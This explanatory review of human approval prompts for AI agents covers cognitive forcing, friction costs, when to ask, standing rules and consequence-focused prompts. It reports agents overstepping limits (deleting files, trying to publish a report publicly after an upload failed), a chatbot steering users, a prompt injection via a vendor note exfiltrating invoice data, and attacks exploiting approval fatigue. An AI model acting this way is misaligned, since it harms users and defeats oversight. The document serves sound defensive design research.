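People who had looked for assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and people who had answered the what-if questions missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from the people who clicked "Proceed". According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the raw comparison shows a reliable advantage only over the what-if question.

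In a second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for differences between people, the assumptions question appears to reduce the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no forcing. But this analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse of their order in the raw data. It also shows people doing better on plans with errors, when in the raw data they did worse. The analysis probably predicted inaccurate feedback by accident, in which case the assumptions question helped. Until somebody checks, the experiment doesn't settle whether forcing people to question a plan works better than letting them click through.

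In separate interviews, five of 12 people went to the draft first, and the questions made people inspect steps of the plan they had skipped. But neither question had a right answer, so people could continue without noticing the error.

Two more experiments are discouraging. In one, by Vejandla and colleagues, 373 participants used biased AI recommendations to make decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that none of three forcing measures reduced the bias, and that the failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Thinking longer may not help someone who has no independent way to tell that a recommendation is biased. A developer who is wrong about where the branches are is in a similar position.

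Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran the other experiment, in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes steered them, for example toward a particular brand. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't reliably different from either of the other figures. With about 30 people in each group, the study can't show that writing a response made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that it helped.

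The evidence is therefore stronger for making people look at a particular fact than for making them reflect. It is also easier to see why looking would help, since a person who reads "Miicr0s0ft" can see that the name is misspelled, while a 30-second wait may not make them think about the request at all.

### What friction costs

The most obvious drawback of friction is the time it takes. A 30-second wait on each prompt, like the one in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, would take up 100 minutes of a day with 200 prompts. Anthropic reports that at companies that adopted Claude Code's automated reviewer, the people using it finished about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project) than others. The difference can't all be attributed to time saved on prompts, because the most productive developers may also be the most eager to try the reviewer.

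Interrupting people takes up their time and can also make them more likely to disregard the message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which security messages competed for attention with the task they interrupted. When the same messages arrived at a quieter moment, people disregarded them much less often. An agent could therefore hold a risky request until the user has finished typing, provided that nothing urgent depends on it.

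Workarounds can remove a forcing function's protection entirely. In many hospitals, a nurse has to scan the barcodes on a patient's wristband and on the medicine, and the computer checks that they match. This interlock is well designed because the wristband is on the patient, so the nurse has to go to the bedside to scan it. But in a 2008 paper on five hospitals, Ross Koppel and colleagues reported 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes that they kept on carts, doorjambs or their own belt rings. At the hospitals whose records the researchers analyzed, nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted.

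Koppel and colleagues listed 31 causes of nurses' workarounds, and many were faults in the system. Barcodes were smudged or torn, wristbands were soaked or chewed, batteries died, and the wireless network dropped out. When a scanner wouldn't read and a patient was in pain, the nurse still had to act. Barcode checks were still worth having. In a 2010 study at a Boston hospital, Eric Poon and colleagues found that non-timing errors in giving medicines were about 41% less common on units that used them.

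Windows Vista, which Microsoft released in 2007, asked for permission whenever a program or settings change needed administrator rights, and usually dimmed the rest of the screen until the user answered. Microsoft reported in 2008 that home users with administrator rights were approving about nine in ten of these prompts, and worried that they were doing so out of habit.

The friction did some good by annoying people. David Cross, a Microsoft manager, said in 2008 that the prompts were meant to annoy users, to press software companies to stop writing programs that demanded administrator rights for no good reason. Over about a year, the number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from roughly 775,000 to 168,000. Windows 7 then dropped the prompts for many changes to Windows' own settings, but independent programmers soon showed that malicious software could use the exempted parts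 of Windows to gain administrator rights without a prompt. The greatest improvement came from people who could remove the need for a prompt. For an agent, those are mostly the people who build its tools. They can, for example, offer a command that lists branches and can't delete them.

Claude Code's users have also found ways to avoid prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic. Users started 25% of interactive sessions with prompts bypassed, and about 62% of users had at some time turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of this may not be a workaround, since a session without prompts may run in a sandbox. But 5% of users had allowed every shell command outright, which leaves few actions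 that need a prompt.

Stricter prompts could lead more people to switch prompts off. If a new confirmation step doubled the share of dangerous actions that users caught, but half the users then switched prompts off, the overall share caught would be the same as before. An experiment can't detect this loss if participants are paid to sit through every prompt. A fair test would let participants turn the prompts off, as they can at work, and count the dangerous actions that ran afterwards.

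Users' tolerance for friction probably depends on the setting. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher, Riva, who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate more friction than consumers, who usually abandon a system that makes them work. The cases of the nurses and the developers suggest that professionals also have limits.

### When friction is worth adding

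Friction is most likely to help when people meet it rarely. Typing a name takes perhaps ten seconds, which is trivial twice a day but maddening 200 times a day. People also get used to a rare confirmation more slowly, and seeing one tells them that the action is unusual. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions need it. Strom and colleagues could pick one drug pair with a known danger, but nobody can list all the ways an agent might overreach, and any dangerous action that isn't on the list gets the ordinary prompt or none. An action that is rare for most people may also be routine for a few, such as the person who cleans up old branches for the whole company. Rare friction therefore suits actions whose effects are severe whatever the user meant, like deleting a live database.

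It also helps to require information that only someone who has read the request would have. A prompt could leave the number of branches out of its summary and ask the user to enter it from the list below. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* provides some support for leaving such gaps. In its two experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected errors in short texts. Partial explanations made people less likely to rely on the AI's wrong answers.

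But a developer who correctly enters "11" may still think the branches are local. It might be better to ask, before the command appears, "Where should these branches be deleted, on this computer or on the team's server?" If the developer chose "this computer", the interface would block a command aimed at the server. This would catch the mistake because it compares the command with what the developer meant, which retyping can't do. One of Buçinca and colleagues' three designs also had people decide first, though they found no reliable difference between it and the other two. The weakness of asking first is that the designer has to guess which misunderstanding to ask about. If the question were how many branches to delete, the same developer might answer correctly and still delete the team's branches from the server.

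Finally, the required step should be hard to complete out of habit. Number matching does this well because the number is different every time, whereas people soon type a fixed phrase such as "I understand" without thinking. But a step that changes every time also takes effort every time, and the more effort it takes, the more tempting it is to work around. Nurses, for example, carried copies of patients' wristband barcodes even though each patient had a different one.

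Typing a repository's name to confirm its deletion is meant to slow a person down, but an agent may now be able to complete or bypass that step itself. GitHub's command-line tool has an option that deletes a repository without asking for its name, and an agent that controls a web browser can read the name in the dialog and type it into the box. The service has to ask for confirmation somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on the user's phone, or deny the agent's login permission to delete repositories.

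## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Designers need a way to work out whether a given prompt is worth showing, because a better confirmation step doesn't settle which actions should have one. People stop reading prompts when an agent asks about everything, but nobody can stop an agent that never asks.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the user doesn't want an action, and *L* the loss if it runs anyway. Without an approval prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*.

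With a prompt, the person stops an unwanted action with probability *r*, the catch rate, which leaves an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. The prompt also costs *k* in time and interruption, whatever the answer. If the user does want the action, there is a chance *w* that they wrongly deny it, at a cost of *D*. Asking is cheaper than not asking when:

*p* × *L* > *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *k* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *D*

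Subtracting the loss that remains from both sides gives a simpler rule:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *D*

The left side is the loss that the prompt prevents on average, and the right side is what the prompt costs.

Suppose that one branch deletion in 1,000 is unwanted and destroys $2,000 worth of a colleague's work. Answering the prompt takes 12 seconds of a developer's time, which costs $0.33 at $100 an hour. (The people with standing rules in Yan's study took about nine seconds per prompt.) Assume for now that nobody wrongly denies anything. If developers catch 14% of unwanted deletions, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, the average prompt prevents $0.28 of loss. If they catch 75%, it prevents $1.50. The prompt is worth showing only if they catch more than about 17%.

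Wrongful denials raise the share of unwanted deletions that developers must catch for a prompt to save more than it costs. If developers wrongly deny 5.9% of safe deletions, the rate at which Yan's participants wrongly denied required actions, and each denial wastes three minutes, a prompt costs another $0.29 on average and that share rises to about 31%.

The designer could also block the action outright, which costs about *D* each time. In the example without wrongful denials, running the deletion without asking has an expected cost of $2.00. Asking a developer who catches 14% costs $2.05, including the losses that still get through, so the designer should block the deletion if blocking costs less than $2.00 and otherwise let it run. Asking a developer who catches 75% costs only $0.83, which makes it the best choice unless blocking costs even less. With an inattentive reviewer, "ask" can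 therefore be worse than both "allow" and "never", even though it looks like a cautious compromise between them.

Long before there were AI agents, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that estimated from the text of an email whether the reader wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut used that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option to decide whether to open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing. People will usually answer correctly when asked whether they want to schedule a meeting, but they often approve actions they don't want, so the rule for approval prompts needs the extra factor *r*.

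### How each prompt weakens the others

The calculation so far assumes a fixed catch rate, but the rate probably falls as the number of prompts grows. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 17% early in their sessions and 5% late in them. At those rates, a prompt in the example would prevent $0.34 of loss at first, just enough to cover its cost, and only $0.10 later.

If the number of prompts explains even part of that fall, a needless prompt costs more than the seconds spent answering it. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) describes this as a negative externality, a cost that falls on others, as pollution does. Suppose a developer answers 200 prompts a day like the one above, and the actions behind them carry a combined expected loss of $400. If one more prompt lowers the catch rate on the others by 0.05 percentage points, it adds $0.20 to the day's expected losses, which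 raises its full cost from $0.33 to $0.53. A team that adds a prompt to protect its own tool has little reason to count the $0.20, because the harm may come through somebody else's tool. The paper discusses taxing the use of people's attention as one possible remedy.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the effect with 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. A model scored each action for risk, and the simulated reviewer saw every action that scored above a threshold. The reviewer made no errors up to a set number of prompts. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further prompt, to a minimum of 20%.

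| Prompts before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about every action was less safe than asking about only some. As Turan acknowledges, this follows directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires, so it isn't evidence about people. The simulation's risk scores separated dangerous actions from safe ones poorly, so the result does show that asking less can be safer even with a poor filter. The levels are probably too optimistic, since real reviewers also make errors when they are fresh.

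An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it asked for approval of 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, though a patient attacker could still wear the reviewer out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attacks designed to induce approval fatigue.

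### Sorting actions by risk

According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft argued in a response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. To apply that advice, a designer has to estimate *L* and *p* for actions the agent hasn't taken yet.

*L* depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action and how far its effects reach. Anthropic graded flagged sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This second grade is more useful for estimating *p*, because users are less likely to want an action that doesn't fit the task they set. The two grades need to be separate because users sometimes deliberately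 ask for very destructive actions.

For a developer who has asked an agent to clean up old branches, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who is affected? | Does it fit the task? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the branches | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Yes | Allow |
| Delete a merged branch on the developer's machine | Yes, easily | The developer | Yes | Allow |
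| Delete unmerged branches on the team's server | Only if someone has a copy | The whole team | Unclear | Ask |
| Post the project's code on a public site | No | The company and its customers | No | Block |

Even poor estimates are enough to decide the extreme cases. If an action would cost at most $20 to fix, and people catch 14% of unwanted actions, a prompt costing $0.33 isn't worthwhile even if one such action in ten is unwanted. If the loss could be $1 million, the prompt is worthwhile even if only three such actions in a million are unwanted. But people would still miss 86% of those unwanted actions, so an action like that also needs a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

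In between, small differences in *p* can change the decision. With a loss of $2,000 and a catch rate of 75%, asking is worthwhile if more than about one action in 4,500 is unwanted. With a catch rate of 14%, the threshold is about one in 850. Measuring *p* that precisely is hard because 10,000 labeled actions would contain only about ten unwanted ones at a rate of one in 1,000, and about two at one in 5,000. The people or models labeling the actions may also disagree. Turan had a model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

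Yan tested how well a model could sort tools in advance from their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, the model identified the main type of action 90% of the time, but gave exactly the same set of labels as human annotators for only 69%. Yan then simulated rules that block a given type of action. The sorting errors let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut this to 11%, but the system then needlessly interrupted 7% of the other tools, up from 4%. The test deliberately included difficult tools, so ordinary ones may cause fewer errors.

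Sorting actions by tool also misses differences between uses of the same tool, so it is better to check what each action would affect at that moment. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, Anthropic's automated reviewer gets the project's current status, which shows what the command would discard. A host application could make the same kind of check before an agent deletes branches. If every commit on those branches also exists in the main project, almost nothing would be lost, so the application doesn't need to ask for approval.

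### What people did with standing rules

Users know things about their own preferences that a designer can't, so it seems sensible to let them decide which actions need their approval. Yan expected that standing rules might give people stronger control than repeated prompts, and tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who didn't work in software.

Participants supervised a scripted assistant through an imaginary day. In the morning it dealt with their inbox and calendar, in the afternoon it got them to the airport, and in the evening it finished their trip plans. The 11 required actions included booking a $35 ride and sending an RSVP to a dinner host. The seven cases of overreach included reading private messages, permanently deleting an old timesheet and posting publicly that the user was traveling. Everyone read the same plain descriptions, but the three groups gave permission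 in different ways.

One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions first, let eight run, and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. No option was preselected. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran without a prompt.

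| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Set standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference wasn't reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time over an 18-action day, because setting them took time.

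The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and people approved the other 133 at a prompt.

It is harder to explain why these participants approved so much more of the overreach they saw. Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts. For example, ten people had banned access to private information, so only people more open to such access saw prompts about it. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the group also allowed more overreach when the actions blocked by "never" rules are counted. Perhaps people felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk. The study can't test that, although participants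 in all three groups reported similarly high control.

Broad categories explain some of the preference for "ask". A ban on spending would have stopped the airport ride as well as the unwanted lounge pass, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions. But both of the actions that involved private information were overreach, so a ban there would have blocked no required actions, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". That was reasonable, since they didn't know what would come up. The problem was that they later approved things they had ruled out before the task. When a prompt offered a kind of action they had said an assistant should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

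Yan's recruitment method is a weakness. The study randomly assigned the people who made the first 100 submissions to the three groups. Yan then recruited more people for the standing-rules group only, to bring its size closer to the others, so 19 of its 35 members weren't part of the random assignment. Without those 19, the gap between standing rules and approving each action was larger, at 25.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create the result. But that comparison includes only 16 people with standing rules, and its confidence interval runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

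The study also lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the result applies to this set of four coarse rules and not to standing rules in general. Over months of use, people might set more "never" rules as they learned what their assistant tended to do, or loosen the rules that got in their way.

An interface could at least make clear that choosing "ask" postpones the decision. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions they would be asked to approve, and how often they would be asked. Narrower rules might also be easier to commit to. Someone who won't let an assistant message just anyone may be happy to let it message a roommate.

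### Checking at intervals

Another way to ask users for approval less often is to let the agent work for a while before they check its progress. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually inspected each step from the beginning until they found the mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that step.

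The researchers turned this into a model of the user's time. Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong, while rare checks leave the user with more steps to search and redo after an error. Given each step's chance of success and the time each part of the process takes, the model works backward from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize expected total time. In one five-step example, all the times are equal and the steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the model schedules checks after the second and third steps, then none until the end.

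In an experiment with 48 people and a simulated agent, these checkpoints cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with checking only at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred them. Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

These results apply to an agent that makes many mistakes. Zhou and colleagues assumed that each step succeeded between 87.5% and 93% of the time, so only about a third of runs would finish without an error. With an agent that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right, the model would schedule far fewer checks. The checks also come after the agent has acted, and the model measures only time. That works for a shopping cart, where the agent can replace a wrong item before anyone pays, but not for an email sent to the wrong person. The researchers suggest adding mandatory checkpoints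 for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. Users can't easily choose those checkpoints by intuition. Participants expected few checks on the shopping task because it looked trivial, although agents often failed at it.

### Reusing an approval within limits

When a user clicks "always allow", the permission often covers far more than they intended. Someone who lets an agent search a folder of sales documents may also have let it search the whole computer, because both searches use the same tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only within a boundary. The boundary limits where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does to it. The prompt offers the user a few boundaries to choose from, such as this file only or the whole sales folder. Later calls run without a new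 prompt unless they cross the chosen boundary. With such a system, approval to delete branches on the developer's machine wouldn't extend to the server.

In 50 real work sessions from six developers, Li and colleagues identified 291 calls that crossed a boundary. In one such case, an agent that had been working in one project later deleted a folder in another. ConLeash detected 278 of the crossings, while ordinary "always allow" permissions detected none. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers labeled the crossings by ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, and many crossings are harmless. About one call in five crossed a boundary, so a developer could still see a lot of prompts.

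Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and an ordinary permission dialog. They chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, where the approval applied only within a boundary, and for 13.3% with the ordinary dialog. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. A new prompt at the boundary protects people only if they read it, and this small study of people interested in AI agents is better evidence that people like bounded approvals than that such approvals catch more dangerous actions.

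People also wrote prohibitions well when the researchers asked for them. Each participant wrote three rules in ordinary words, such as one against sending a tax form to anyone, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. It failed on vague rules like "don't touch my photos." Yan's participants rarely chose "never" for a whole category, so specific prohibitions may be more useful than broad ones.

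### Predicting what the user would answer

A system could go further and answer new requests itself, based on how the user answered earlier ones. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with which tools. They then gave a language model part of each person's answers, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly, and had it predict the rest.

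The model was right 85.1% of the time. A system that always predicted "yes" would have been right 69% of the time, because people had granted that share of the requests in the test. With no earlier answers from the user, the model's accuracy was only 66.9%. Answers from just one to four earlier tasks raised it to 77.7%.

More important for safety, the model predicted a grant for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. If those refusals were right, this is equivalent to an unsafe-approval rate of about 15% for approval prompts. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the model's high-confidence predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to answer the rest. The test also left out all requests where people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which are probably the hardest to predict.

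### When past approvals record fatigue

Reuse and prediction both treat earlier answers as a record of what the user wants, but a tired user may have answered only to make the prompt go away. Before starting the ConLeash study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

The catch rate shows how serious this objection is. Suppose a person approves every action they want and 86% of the actions they don't want. Each approval then multiplies the odds that they wanted the action by only 1 / 0.86, or about 1.16. An approval from a more careful person, who approves only 25% of unwanted actions, multiplies the odds by four. Matching that evidence would take about ten approvals from the first person, even if the ten clicks were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because someone who didn't read the first prompt probably didn't read the next nine.

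Old answers can also be unreliable because people misunderstood what a task needed, even if they weren't tired. Wu and colleagues began by asking participants about their privacy concerns, and warned them with every permission question that the assistant might ask for data it didn't need. Participants still often shared too much. When they mistakenly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from such answers will repeat their mistakes.

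People's approvals can also conflict with their stated preferences. In Yan's study, some people first said "never" to an action and later approved it. They may have changed their minds for good reason or clicked without thinking. A system that learned only from clicks would record all these approvals as permission. Asking people afterward whether they were fine with what had happened, as Yan did at the end of the study, would help distinguish these cases.

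But the objection doesn't rule out all learning from approvals. If a developer has approved the same read-only command fifty times, the system can reasonably run it without asking, even if the developer never read the prompts, because the command can do little harm. Past answers are a much worse basis for allowing an action that could cause a large loss. For those actions, a system could propose a narrow rule and have the user confirm it when they aren't busy, or count only the answers that the user gave early in a session and took some time over. Nobody seems to have tested how well such filters separate considered answers from reflexive ones.

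### Approving a plan

Users can also approve a whole plan at once. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but send back 39% of plans, so they are probably reading at least some of the plans.

The rule for when to ask also supports requesting approval for a whole plan instead of for each action. Suppose a plan covers 30 actions, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being unwanted and a loss of $2,000 if it is. The expected loss is $60. Thirty separate prompts would cost about $10 of the developer's time, so they would be worthwhile only if the developer caught more than about 17% of the unwanted actions. Reading the plan for two minutes would cost $3.33, so the developer would need to catch less than 6% of them to justify it.

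However, people can't reject an action that the plan doesn't mention. If only a third of the unwanted actions are visible in the plan, the developer has to catch about 17% of the visible ones, and most of the advantage disappears. An agent can also fail to follow an accurate plan. When Zhou and colleagues watched people use commercial agents, the most common error they saw was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case, the agent listed July 4 but selected July 9.

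Some actions aren't in the plan because the agent chooses them only while carrying it out. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A plan to "upload the report" would have looked harmless, and the person approving it would have had no reason to ask what the agent would do if the upload failed.

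An approved plan is therefore more useful as a boundary than as blanket permission. Actions that clearly fit the plan could run without a prompt, and the agent would have to ask before doing anything else. Those prompts would be rarer and more likely to matter. If one in 20 departures from the plan were unwanted, a prompt would prevent $14 of loss on average, even if the developer caught only 14% of unwanted actions. Deciding whether an action fits is difficult because a plan in ordinary words is open to interpretation. "Remove old branches", for example, may or may not include branches on the server. A simple program could check each deletion against a plan that lists the 11 branches and their locations. But an agent can write such a plan only after it has looked at the branches, so the user may have to approve the goal first and the exact list later.

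## What a prompt must show for approval to be informed

From a list of 11 branches and their locations, the developer can see exactly what the agent will delete, but not whether one of the branches holds the only copy of a colleague's work. A prompt can present the same request as a description, an exact action or a consequence, and agreeing to one doesn't mean agreeing to the others. As O'Neill argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), people consent to specific propositions about a situation, and their consent doesn't carry over even to closely related ones. For example, a patient who gives blood for a cholesterol test hasn't agreed to a genetic test on the same sample. Likewise, a developer who agrees to "remove old branches" hasn't agreed to destroy a colleague's work, even if one command does both.

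| What the user approves | How the request might read | What the user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A description | "Remove old branches that are no longer needed" | Which branches, and where they are |
| The exact action | `git push origin --delete`, followed by 11 branch names | Whether any branch holds work that exists nowhere else |
| The consequence | "Deletes 11 branches from the team's server. Two contain a colleague's unmerged work." | Which command will run |

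A description of an action can differ from what the agent then does. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. A prompt that states the consequence of an action therefore also needs to show the exact action. Otherwise, the user can't be sure that the approved command is the one that will run.

### Commands that hide their effects

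Most prompts for shell commands show the exact action and leave the user to work out the consequence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how that can go wrong. It covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub issues. Of these 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm. In the 207 reports of harm or attacks, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and the rest leaked secrets. Where it was clear whether the user recovered the data, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

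Besides the 31 reports of prompts that showed a command without its effect, the researchers give an example from Codex. A user asks it to replace the word "hello" in a file just outside the project folder. The prompt shows a script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches the file for the result. The user only needs to know that one word in one file will change. The prompt also has an option to allow `sed -i`, which edits files in place, without asking again, so a user who wanted only this edit could create a standing rule that covers edits to any file.

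Short commands such as `python3 setup.py` and `cargo build` can hide even more. `cargo build` compiles a project but also runs build scripts that come with its components, and a malicious script can read the user's login key.

These reports can't show how often uninformative prompts cause damage, or whether a clearer prompt would have changed anyone's answer.

The researchers built YoloFS, a file system that asks users to approve effects instead of commands. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, the prompt shows the file, the operation and the program making the request. A developer can judge a request to read a login key without knowing how a build tool works. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed user input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. A program answered every prompt with "allow", so the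 test measured how many prompts people would face but not how well they would answer them.

Another way to learn a command's effects is to run it first where it can do no lasting harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in a container without network access and reports the observed effects to an automated reviewer. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. The researchers tested Caper on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one, the program the command started also destroyed a file it shouldn't have touched.

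| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them, but only observation let the reviewer stop blocking harmless work. The reviewer was a model, so these rates don't apply to people, but people also can't distinguish two requests that look identical. In one case, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the reviewer to block the command.

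A trial run can't safely show effects outside the container. If an agent tried to delete branches on the team's server, Caper would record only a failed connection. A read-only check of what the branches contain would work better in that case. A malicious program might also detect the trial run and wait until the real run to do harm, and Wu and colleagues didn't test against an attacker who does this.

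### When a permitted step completes a forbidden workflow

Sometimes neither the command nor its immediate effect shows the problem. In the main example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and lets it share "summary totals only" with an outside auditor. Following instructions planted in a vendor's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the email tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's restriction only because of where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier.

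The researchers call this a cumulative authorization failure. To help people notice it, they designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The user's original restriction appears word for word at the top, and below it the file's history appears beside the exact transfer about to happen. Just above the buttons is a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The ledger doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare the statement with the restriction. The user can also open the recorded events behind the statement.

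In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each used one of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions, half about safe requests and half about unsafe ones, for a total of 960. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
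|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and every earlier event, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

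Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which reorganized the log's contents.

That last step remains statistically uncertain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger, but only 20 people used each interface, and one person's six answers tend to resemble each other. Someone who approved everything would add six unsafe approvals, while the average log user gave about two. Three people who approved everything could therefore have produced the whole difference of ten if they happened to use the log and not the ledger.

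Using a model that allowed for differences between people and between scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The model gave a 95% chance that the true effect was between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes no difference. If the ledger reduces unsafe approvals by about eight points, a study would probably need at least 90 people per interface to have a good chance of detecting it. The 31-point gap between the conventional prompt and the ledger is much harder to attribute to chance.

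The catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because half of the requests were unsafe. The ledger also didn't help when people had to connect several earlier steps to recognize a violation. In those cases, they approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of files, and that a diagram might work better.

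The ledger also takes longer and leads to more wrongful denials than a conventional prompt. At the values used earlier for the branch deletion ($100 an hour, and three minutes lost per wrongful denial), the extra time and denials cost about $0.76 per prompt. On the study's figures, the ledger is worth that cost only if the action's expected loss is more than about $2.50. The conventional prompt would therefore be slightly better for the branch deletion, which had an expected loss of $2.00. The ledger would easily be worth the time for an action that could leak a company's code.

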